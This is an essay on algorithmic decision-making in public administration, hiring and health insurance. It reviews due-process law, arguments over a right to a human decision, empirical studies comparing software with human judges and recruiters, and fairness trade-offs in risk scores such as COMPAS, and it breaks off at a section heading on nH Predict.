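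Incentives are the harder problem, because whoever deploys a system chooses what it optimises for. An insurer that saves money on each refusal has little reason to choose a goal that suits patients. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, altered its detention tool so that it never recommended release. De Liban doubts that markets or elections will correct this. He writes that one developer has won $6 billion in contracts for Medicaid eligibility systems, although its systems failed in similar ways in several states. He puts more hope in organised pressure from the people affected, backed by lawsuits.

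Some deployers do want what the affected person wants. New America describes an organisation, mRelief, that lets people answer ten questions anonymously by text message and tells them whether they qualify for public assistance and how to apply. Its software checks people against eligibility rules, as Indiana's did, but mRelief set it up to help them claim benefits.

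## The case from fair procedure: a human decision, or at least a real hearing

An agency could use accurate software for a good purpose and still leave the people affected with nobody to talk to. Advocates of fair procedure object to this however good the results are. Some think only a human should make certain decisions about another person. Others would let software decide, as long as people get a warning, the reasons and a real chance to argue back.

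People take part in every automated decision by choosing its target, data and threshold. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that a demand for "a human decision" is meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the case after the software has classified it. European data protection law includes a right of roughly this kind, which applies to companies and some public bodies. Huq examines the arguments for such a right and rejects them all.

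### Judging the person rather than the group

A risk score describes a group, but many people feel that a state should act against someone only for that person's own conduct. This idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court drew on a related idea of dignity when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances.

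Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show what group evidence lacks. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now. A friend walks past the laptop and believes the same thing because the screen looks blue to her. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight. Her belief depended on what the screen showed, while the owner would have believed it was blue regardless.

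The difference matters for punishment because, if courts convicted people on group statistics, a man's chance of going to prison wouldn't depend on whether he had committed the crime, so the threat of prison wouldn't deter him. Huq agrees, but replies that most official uses of machine learning predict what people will do rather than assign blame for what they did. Governments already rely on population figures when they require seat belts and vaccinations, and he sees no reason they shouldn't do the same for bail and parole. Software can also take in facts about the individual, and human judges often rely on generalisations.

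The seat belt comparison is weak because everyone has to wear a seat belt and the burden is small. A high risk score keeps one defendant in jail while another goes home, partly because of what other people did. But a judge who detains a defendant because "people like this tend to run" is also judging him by what other people did, using memory instead of a score. The argument from individual judgment therefore seems to be a stronger objection to detaining people based on predictions, whoever makes them, than to using software.

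### Reasons that a person can answer

Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. People in Taylor's position often know something that isn't in their file. They can supply it only if they learn why the agency refused them and can speak to someone who will listen and has the power to change the decision.

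Fair procedure requires that the stated reasons be the ones that decided the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) examines a plan in Nevada to have AI read the transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and draft a recommendation, which a human referee would then sign or revise. This was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive reasons under a referee's name, but a referee who spends five minutes on a case can't have weighed much of the evidence herself. If the claimant found a flaw in the reasoning, it would be hard to tell whether the reasoning was the referee's or the AI's.

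Huq answers that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that the designers of a decision system had reasons for choosing its goal and data, even if they made those choices long before Taylor applied. He also argues that when the law makes a decision depend only on a fixed list of facts, an applicant gains nothing by bringing up others.

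His main objection is about who would use a right of appeal. Some would be Catherine Taylors, whom the software has wronged, but others would be "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it has correctly refused. Money, knowledge and social class may be a better guide to who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest claims from false ones. Mistaken reversals harm other people, since a benefit paid to the wrong person could have gone to a needier one. He also notes that after the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, the gaps between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew as well.

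Huq would rather spend the money on auditing the whole system. In his view, what matters in Taylor's case is whether a flawed system classified her, and a single mistake doesn't establish that. This may satisfy whoever runs the housing program, but it doesn't get Taylor her housing. His point about fixed lists of facts doesn't fit her case either, because she had no new kind of fact to offer; the record was wrong about one the rules already counted. Audits are good at finding faults that recur across thousands of files but much worse at finding an error in just one, which only the person concerned may notice. The sentencing evidence shows that judges with more discretion differ more, but it doesn't show much about what happens when someone corrects a mistaken record.

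### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

Objections based on software's mistakes weaken as software improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that democratic equality is a reason to keep human judges even if machines made better decisions. They think people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, so that each can think "there but for the grace of god". Their model is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. Because software has nothing comparable to lose, they suggest that courts won't be ready for robot judges until they have robot defendants.

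In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

This theory fits juries better than it fits most officials who decide about benefits, parole or asylum. An American immigration judge is very unlikely to seek asylum in the United States, and few parole board members expect to come before a parole board. If reversible roles were essential, many existing human decisions would fail this test, just as automated ones do. And if the purpose of reversibility is to make judges careful and even-handed, a society might achieve that in some other way.

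Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human decision, because mercy is a gift and nobody is entitled to it. That seems correct, but a prisoner with no right to mercy can still make the smaller complaint that nobody in the procedure is able to show it.

### Whether people treat people better

Huq thinks a hearing before a person may often be less dignified than an automated decision, though defenders of human judges tend to assume the opposite. In a crowded court or welfare office, an official may rush through the case, discuss the applicant's failings in public and dislike her for bad reasons or no reason. Some people might prefer an impersonal form. In *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, Frankel (2025) similarly argues that software, which has no motives of its own, could shield immigrants from official cruelty and political pressure. He notes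 that immigration judges rarely explain their bond decisions in writing, so the human process can be as opaque as software.

But political pressure can also affect the software. ICE altered its detention tool, and Frankel acknowledges that immigration officials also overrode recommendations to release people.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the habit of defending machines by listing human failings. They argue that such comparisons leave out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machine decisions are unsuitable for ethical questions. On his view, people would therefore still decide most criminal trials, while software could decide bail, hiring and welfare eligibility.

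For those decisions he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the software doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards. Relying on industry standards is a weakness, because it protects people only as well as the industry does. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a broader right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right to a human decision has failed, both as a way to get accurate decisions and as a way to protect dignity. But he wants the law to use other means to protect people's ability to act for themselves, and doesn't think that having a human somewhere in the process is enough.

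### What American due process requires

The more moderate position starts from existing law. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that a statute entitles someone to as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before a state stops welfare payments, it must let recipients appear in person before the official who decides and question witnesses.

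Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits after a review on paper, without a prior hearing. It said judges should weigh three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much an added safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

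Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that automated decisions can often pass this test. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer, which officials may rely on because they choose what to measure and what to do about the reading. An agency can also estimate software's error rates before using it, which is hard to do with a new official. They conclude that no agency should rule out algorithms altogether, although they accept that *Goldberg* may still bar algorithms from deciding state welfare benefits. In a short essay summarising the article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) add that agencies should keep ways for officials to "engage empathically with the public".

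### A cut in home-care hours, step by step

Suppose a woman can't get out of bed alone, and her state's Medicaid program pays for 56 hours of home care a week. New software cuts this to 32 hours. She asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, and for the state to pay an expert to examine the software.

A judge would begin with her interest, which counts heavily in her favour. Losing 24 hours of care a week means she may lie in bed for much of the day, and winning the case a year later wouldn't undo that. Courts have held that a state must offer a *Goldberg* hearing before it ends someone's Medicaid benefits.

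Courts also weigh the risk of error. In *Mathews*, appeals reversed 3.3 percent of decisions, and the Supreme Court thought this low enough that no prior hearing was needed. Coglianese and Lehr expect courts to accept error rates below 5 percent, and found that courts have rejected rates of about 50 percent. Judges have been inconsistent about rates in between. One court called 19 percent slight, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice called about 12 percent high.

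Reversal rates also miss everyone who was wrongly refused and didn't appeal. An agency can compare a prediction of rearrest with later arrests, but no later event shows how many hours of home care the woman needed. The state could report that its software accurately reproduces past assessments, but the judge would learn little from that if those assessments were poor. Coglianese and Lehr suggest delaying each cut so that people can ask for a hearing first, which would protect them and produce data on reversals. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* proposes that agencies have people decide a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with the software's. A large gap would show that something was wrong, but not whether the people or the software had erred.

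The judge then turns to the government's costs. The state has to pay for an official's time in every ordinary hearing. If the expert charges $60,000 and home care costs $20 an hour, the fee is more than twice the value of the woman's lost hours, about $25,000 a year, so a judge who considers her case alone would probably refuse the request.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that this way of counting is a mistake. When the Supreme Court refused full hearings to suspended schoolchildren in *Goss v. Lopez*, it reasoned that schools would have to pay for one at every suspension. But once an expert finds a fault in software and a programmer fixes it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Suppose the fault that cut this woman's hours has done the same to 400 people. Fixing it would restore care worth about $10 million a year. Even with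 only a one-in-twenty chance of finding such a fault, the expected gain would be $500,000 a year, more than eight times the expert's fee.

Citron's arithmetic is convincing, but the $10 million would go to the patients and come out of the state's budget. A state that wanted to save money would have little reason to pay someone to look for the fault, so the woman needs a court to order the examination.

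### Citron's repairs

Citron wants to change more than how costs are counted, because she thinks automation weakens hearings even where people still get them. Benefit systems in California and Texas cut people off without telling them beforehand. Other people received notices that gave almost no reasons, so they couldn't prepare an answer. They then faced hearing officers who were likely to assume that the computer was right. The law offers no remedy for that bias, though it does disqualify officers for others, such as a financial interest in the case.

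She proposes that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. The woman in the example could then learn which answer on which form had made her lose the 24 hours. Agencies would train hearing officers to expect mistakes from software, and officers who relied on its output would have to explain why in writing. Citron would also keep software away from decisions that call for discretion, which the law often indicates by stating that an official "may" act.

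Citron's other proposals concern rules that end up in software without being formally adopted. A US agency that wants to make a new rule usually has to publish a draft and let the public comment. A programmer who translates a policy into code can change it without going through that process. Colorado's benefits system prompted caseworkers to ask whether homeless people applying for food stamps were beggars, though neither federal nor state policy called for the question. The same system applied illegal income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid. She proposes that vendors publish their source code and that agencies test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and whenever the policy changes.

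These remedies suit software that applies written rules, which is mostly what Citron was writing about. An audit trail can show that a rule about foot problems reduced someone's hours. It reveals much less when a program has learned to weigh hundreds of facts together. Coglianese and Lehr admit that nobody can easily tell why machine learning made a particular prediction, and that few claimants, lawyers or hearing officers could question it competently. They suggest a body of neutral statistical experts, or a review by experts before the agency adopts the system. So Coglianese and Lehr, who defend automated government, want something close to what Citron wants, but they would put most of the scrutiny before the first decision, when the people affected don't yet know they have a complaint.

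### What courts have asked for

Courts required agencies to explain their decisions long before agencies used machine learning. Citron cites *Vargas v. Trainor* (1974), in which a federal appeals court found that notices violated due process because they didn't include the reasons people's benefits were being reduced. In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), the same court faulted computer-generated notices that left out which rule of thumb the claimant had broken. Both rulings required the agency to give people enough information to dispute its decision, but neither required a human to make the original decision.

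Huq reports that in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score used in sentencing may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The ruling keeps a human judge in charge, but it is difficult to enforce. A judge who always follows the score can list other considerations, and the offender has no way to show that they made no difference. Limiting the score's weight also does not by itself help the offender dispute it. The older rulings on notices offer more in that respect, because anyone can read a notice and see whether it contains a reason.

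### Why employers and insurers mostly escape these duties

The *Mathews* test applies when government action threatens someone's life, liberty or property. A private company that turns down a job applicant isn't the government, so a judge wouldn't weigh the test's three factors. The older applicants whom iTutorGroup's software rejected could rely on the law against age discrimination, but the Constitution gave them no right to a notice, a reason or a hearing. A patient whose private insurer refuses to pay for an operation must likewise rely on the insurance contract and any appeal rights provided by statute.

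The difference makes some sense when an applicant can try another employer, but less when many employers buy the same software and she may get the same score wherever she applies. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes giving individuals a right to challenge AI decisions, including those about university admissions and loans. The proposed right borrows from due process. In the United States, a legislature would have to create such a right against private companies.

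## Do the systems judge better than the people they replace?

A person's need for a hearing depends partly on how often the software is wrong and whether an official would have been wrong less often. Grove's 2000 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 136 earlier studies, found that formulas usually matched or beat experts. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and their lead was larger when the experts had interviewed the person. But those studies predate the machine-learning systems that agencies and employers now buy. Later research has used records of hundreds of thousands of real cases and, more recently, randomised experiments.

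### Bail, parole and the people nobody released

In the best-known modern comparison, published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied bail decisions using records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a program to predict missed hearings. They estimated that if the city had jailed the people with the highest predicted risk instead of those the judges chose, missed hearings could have fallen by up to 25 percent with the same number in jail. The city could instead have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people with no more missed hearings. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when predicting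 misconduct before trial.

Studies like these rely on incomplete records. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court only if it releases him before trial, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only if it hires her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 men with identical files come before a parole board, which releases the 50 who seem calm in the interview. Police rearrest 10 of them, or 20 percent. The 50 who seemed angry stay in prison, but if the board had released them, police would have rearrested 20, or 40 percent. A program trained only on the released men's files and rearrests predicts a 20 percent risk for all 100, because their files are identical. The board then appears to have kept 50 fairly safe men in prison for no reason, even though the anger it saw in the interviews was a sign of higher risk.

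The bail researchers got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. They trained their program on defendants released by strict judges, then checked it on the larger group released by lenient ones. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, point out that this works only up to the release rate of the most lenient official. If that official releases 40 percent of people, the program can't be checked on the other 60 percent.

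Laqueur and Copus studied New York State's parole board, which granted release in only about a fifth of cases between 2012 and 2015. They trained a program to predict any arrest within three years and any arrest for a violent felony, using 91 facts about each of 4,168 men the board had released. They then used the program to score everyone who had come before the board. The predicted risk was about the same for the men the board had refused as for those it had released.

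They then looked for signs that the refused men were more dangerous than they appeared from their files. Some had a second hearing, usually about two years later. A separate program, trained to predict the board's decisions, had given these men an average 20 percent chance of release at the first hearing. The board released 24 percent of them at the second, which would be surprising if it had seen damning evidence that was missing from the files. Another 6,784 refused men left prison when their sentences ran out. The risk program predicted that 9 percent of them would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 percent were. In 2017, after press criticism, the board's release rate rose to 31 percent. The program predicted that 15 percent of that year's parolees would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the whole error came from the men whom the board would previously have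 refused, those men were about 50 percent riskier than predicted.

The files did understate the risk somewhat, so Laqueur and Copus also ran their calculations assuming that every man refused parole was twice as likely to be arrested as the program predicted. Even then, the board could have freed 49 percent of the men instead of 20 percent without raising the arrest rate. Or it could have freed the same number as it did and cut the share arrested for a violent felony from 6 percent to 3 percent.

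This is good evidence that the board didn't release the men least likely to be arrested, but weaker evidence that it couldn't identify them. Among released men, only about 1 percent of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that holds murderers longer may be punishing them or avoiding bad publicity, rather than misjudging their risk. Laqueur and Copus can't tell which explanation is right, and they don't recommend that the board adopt their program. A low-risk prisoner stays in prison whichever is right, but a better score would help him only if the board had misjudged his risk.

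### COMPAS against amateurs

Researchers can avoid the gap in the records by giving people and software the same past cases, all with known outcomes. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) did this with COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. The study recruited 400 people online, who each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent.

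Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only five facts, all relevant. Participants learned after every guess whether they were right, and nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so nobody had to adjust for a rare event. Judges work in much less helpful conditions and may never learn how their predictions turned out.

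Lin and colleagues ran the experiment again with 645 people. Under conditions like the original ones, they got almost the same result, with people right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked participants to predict rearrest for violent crime, which happened to only 11 percent of defendants. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People were right 83 percent of the time if they learned the answers as they went along, but only 60 percent if they didn't. They kept overestimating the risk, although the instructions repeatedly told them how rare these rearrests were.

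COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is no better than you would get by predicting that nobody will be rearrested. A fairer test is how well people and software rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues ran this test on records from two states that used another tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten extra facts about each defendant. The table shows the share of all reoffenders who were ranked in the riskier half. A random ranking would put 50 percent there.

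| Records | People | LSI-R | The researchers' own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern state, 9 percent reoffended | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Midwestern state, 29 percent reoffended | 57% | 62% | 66% |

The extra facts improved the formula's ranking but improved the people's only slightly. This matches Dawes's older finding that experts are good at interpreting facts but bad at combining them.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the original study contested these results. Some lawyers have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that courts don't need risk tools. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) counters that valid tools can correct a natural but mistaken belief that people who were recently violent will probably be violent again. Lin and colleagues' results support this, since their participants made much the same mistake.

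No judges took part in either experiment, so the comparison with professionals is indirect. The scores are also weak, since COMPAS was wrong about roughly one defendant in three on the original records.

### Interviews by a machine, decisions by a person

The largest recent experiment was in hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

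Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 percent more likely to start a job and keep it for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use.

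These results show that software can be good at asking questions, but not whether it should decide whom to hire, because people made every decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI may also have received more offers because recruiters were kinder to people they hadn't met than to those they had interviewed themselves. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later.

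The 2026 version of the paper, by Jabarian and Henkel, adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls the productivity result "narrower" than the findings on offers and retention. Jabarian and Henkel's paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as chief AI economist at the partner company after the study ended.

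Applicants mostly seemed content. When they had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI, and those it interviewed reported gender discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by people (3.3 percent against 6.0). But 5 percent ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical trouble in 7 percent of cases. An applicant who loses a job offer because of a bad connection has been treated unfairly, even if the average applicant benefits.

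*Better Together* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 36,862 applicants in which software had more influence over who went forward. Candidates who came through an AI interview passed the final round 20 percentage points more often than those who came through résumé screening. The experiment didn't measure performance in the job, so it used the final interview as a proxy. Five months later, 23 percent of the people who had passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21 percent of those who had failed it and 41 percent of those who made the shortlist. The small gap between those who passed and those who failed the AI interview is only a reason for caution, because LinkedIn profiles are a crude measure and other employers may want different skills.

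### Placing refugees: a prediction put to the test

Many governments decide where a refugee will live, often without considering where that person could find work. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) proposed basing the decision on past records. Their program builds a separate model for each place, which predicts a refugee's chance of employment there from characteristics such as age, sex and country of origin. It then assigns families to places to maximize total predicted employment, while still filling each place's quota. The gain comes from better matches, such as placing a French-speaking refugee in a French-speaking Swiss canton rather than a German-speaking one.

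The researchers tested the program on past arrivals. It predicted that better placement would have raised employment from 34 to 48 percent among refugees in the United States, and from 15 to 26 percent in Switzerland. These gains were only forecasts, because no refugees were actually moved, and the researchers called for a randomised trial.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, that the Swiss migration office placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For half of them, software recommended the canton where it predicted the best fit, and for the other half it picked a canton at random within the same quotas. Placement officers could overrule any recommendation but didn't know which ones were random. They followed 97 percent of all recommendations.

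Adults in the randomly placed group worked for 22.3 percent of their first three years. The matched group worked for 2.2 percentage points more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 4.3. The gap widened over time. After three years, 47.7 percent of the randomly placed cases had at least one adult in work, and matching added 5.2 points. Measured per person, the gain was 4.6 points, a little under half of the 11 points the 2018 test predicted for Switzerland. Bansak and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to tighter quotas and to the few facts the software could use. The Swiss register doesn't record education, work experience or knowledge of the local language.

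One trial isn't enough to show how much to discount other forecasts of this kind. But it gives agencies a reason to ask vendors for results from real use, since tests on old records leave out the quotas, missing data and changing conditions that the software will face. Conditions changed a great deal during this trial. Matching had no detectable effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, whose first years fell during the pandemic, but it added 3.9 points to the share of months worked for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the likely explanation is that models trained on the pre-pandemic labour market ranked the cantons poorly until conditions returned to normal.

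The trial compared the software with a lottery because Switzerland normally uses something close to a lottery within quotas. The software did better, but the trial doesn't show that it would beat an officer who had met the family and knew the cantons. That hardly matters to the refugees if a lottery is the only alternative. Their interests also overlap with the government's more than usual. Bansak and colleagues estimate that the government is about 1,300 francs better off per adult over three years, mostly because it pays less support, and most refugees presumably want a job too. Some might prefer to live near friends even if work is harder to find there, but the software was built to maximise months in work, and the Swiss system takes account of refugees' wishes only in narrow cases such as close family ties or health needs.

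### When an accurate score measures the wrong thing

Comparing a program with an official makes sense only if both predict something worth predicting. Obermeyer's study of the Optum tool, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, shows that a program can make accurate predictions and still choose very badly because it predicts the wrong thing.

Obermeyer and three colleagues published the study in 2019, using data from a large academic hospital on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. The tool gave each patient a score, and those in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for consideration. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the tool would have passed the usual check of how accurately it predicted cost.

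The researchers instead compared how sick the patients were. At the cutoff score, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Costs for equally ill Black and white patients differed by about $1,800 a year. If the hospital had applied the same standard of sickness to everyone, the Black share of patients qualifying automatically would have risen from about 18 to about 47 percent. Doctors had some say over who entered the program, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

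After outside researchers with access to the data showed the company the harm, it confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with them on a score that instead predicted a combination of health and cost. This change reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 percent, though the patients' records and the method stayed much the same.

Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, which is partly why Laqueur and Copus focused on violent felonies. Comparisons of arrest records with surveys of crime victims suggest that uneven policing explains little of the racial gap in arrests for violent crime, but police have much more discretion over whom to arrest for drug possession.

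### Accurate for whom?

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulating such tools, summarises ProPublica's findings. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly classed as higher risk (ProPublica's figures were 45 and 23 percent). White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to be wrongly classed as low risk.

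The vendor, then called Northpointe, replied that the score meant roughly the same thing for everyone. Among defendants classed as higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their sums right, since this is the conflict that arises whenever groups reoffend at different rates. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that gives its size:

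FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

The equation can be derived by counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a score has a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both.

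| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60 percent) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60 percent of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

People who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. The same thing happened in Broward County, where ProPublica found that 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Putting those rates into the equation, with each group's PPV and TPR, gives false positive rates of about 44 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

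A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the TPR would fall from 60 to about 26 percent. The score would then miss roughly three-quarters of the reoffenders in that group, and many of their victims may live in the same neighbourhoods. A more accurate score would shrink the gap between the groups' false positive rates by making all false positives rarer. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care most about the false positive rate, since that is his chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge naturally asks about the PPV, because she wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend.

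The equation applies to people's predictions as well as to software's. If a judge's detentions were equally well founded in both groups, she would produce the same imbalance, though nobody could see it in her files. Dressel and Farid found COMPAS neither more nor less fair than their untrained volunteers. The Broward figures therefore give good reason to object to detaining people on weak predictions, but little reason to prefer unaided judges. The equation also takes the base rate as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51 percent is too high, and some of the people whom both sides counted as reoffenders were arrested for conduct that would not have led to a white person's arrest.

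In some places, reducing racial disparities doesn't require a painful trade-off. Laqueur and Copus calculate that New York's parole board could have removed racial disparities in its release rates and still freed almost as many people as a purely risk-based policy would allow, without any increase in arrests. The board's decisions followed risk so loosely that nearly any consistent policy would have made both possible.

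### Which decisions favour software

Software most clearly outperforms officials at predicting a recorded event, such as a missed hearing or an arrest, from facts in a file, especially when officials rarely learn how their earlier predictions turned out. Bail and parole decisions fit this description well. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the largest estimates rely on inferring what people kept in custody would have done if released. They also assume that officials would follow the software's score, but an official using the software may do better or worse than either alone.

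Refugee placement has the best kind of evidence, a randomised trial that measured an outcome refugees probably value. The gain was modest, and the trial compared the system with random placement. In hiring, experiments support letting software conduct interviews. It is much less clear whether software picks better workers, because employers seldom hire people it has rejected and so rarely learn how well they would have done the job.

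In medicine, the results depend on the task. Formulas often did better than doctors in older studies, but in the few studies comparing simple diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment on the same patients, the rules rarely did better. Mostly the rules and the doctors differed in how cautious they were, and whichever ruled out disease in more patients also missed more cases.

For several decisions, such as how many hours of home care someone should get, there is little to check either a system's judgment or a person's against. An insurer that refuses to pay for an operation may never learn whether the patient needed it. Asylum decisions are even harder to check, because a government that deports someone seldom finds out whether their fear was justified.

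## When the deployer gains from saying no: health insurance

An insurer knows immediately how much it saved by refusing care, even when it can't tell whether the refusal was right. In Medicare Advantage, for example, the US government pays private plans to cover people entitled to Medicare. A plan collects its premiums and federal money whether or not a member has an operation, so refusing to cover the operation leaves it with more.

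A health plan gains from refusing a treatment whether or not the refusal is correct. Some refusals are correct, since doctors often earn money from the treatments they recommend, and some treatments are useless or risky.

### Where software enters a request

A request usually starts when a doctor recommends a treatment. The clinic sends the insurer a form and parts of the patient's record, and the insurer compares them with its coverage rules before it agrees to pay (prior authorization). If the patient is already in a hospital or nursing facility, the insurer checks from time to time whether she still needs to be there. It can also refuse to pay after the care has been given. Insurers call all of this utilization review.

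Insurers can use software to find the diagnosis in the record, compare the request with the rules, recommend an answer and draft the letter. Clinics use software too, to gather evidence, fill in the insurer's forms and write appeals. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the team's January 2026 journal article on this "arms race". It cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organisation of state regulators. The survey found that 84 percent of insurers used AI somewhere in their operations, with 37 percent using it for prior authorization, 44 percent for deciding claims and 56 percent for utilization management in a broad sense.

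Those percentages include both insurers whose software approves routine scans and insurers whose software recommends refusals, a difference that matters greatly to patients. Outsiders can't easily find out which kind they are dealing with. Fewer than a quarter of insurers told doctors and hospitals when they had used AI, and only half had a process for deciding when to tell patients. One large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, which Mello and colleagues think is too many for anyone to oversee properly.

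They also warn about training software on an insurer's past decisions. Suppose an insurer has refused 300 of 1,000 requests for a stay in a rehabilitation centre, and 100 of the refused patients needed the stay. If 10 of those 100 appealed and won, the records still contain 290 refusals. Software trained on the final decisions learns to refuse people like the other 90. Its refusals then enter the records used to train the next version. Testing the software against the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would count the 90 wrongful refusals as correct.

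Clinics can face the same problem when they decide which denials to appeal. Some tools predict whether an appeal will succeed from the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer has repeatedly rejected appeals for a treatment, the tool will predict that new ones will probably fail. The clinic may then stop appealing, and the insurer benefits from its earlier rejections.

Mello and colleagues do see a good use for AI here. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests. Many are for care that is plainly covered, and software could approve those at once, leaving reviewers more time for difficult cases. Software could also stop clinics from sending incomplete requests, which insurers sometimes refuse just because information is missing. The researchers would require insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional judges every harder case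 without an AI summary recommending a denial. They acknowledge that this would save less time, and that there is little hard evidence about how well any of these tools work.

An approve-only rule seems the most promising safeguard in their brief, since the insurer, not the patient, pays for a mistaken approval. But a reviewer who receives only the requests that the software did not approve may reasonably guess that something is wrong with them, even if the file contains no recommendation.

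### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

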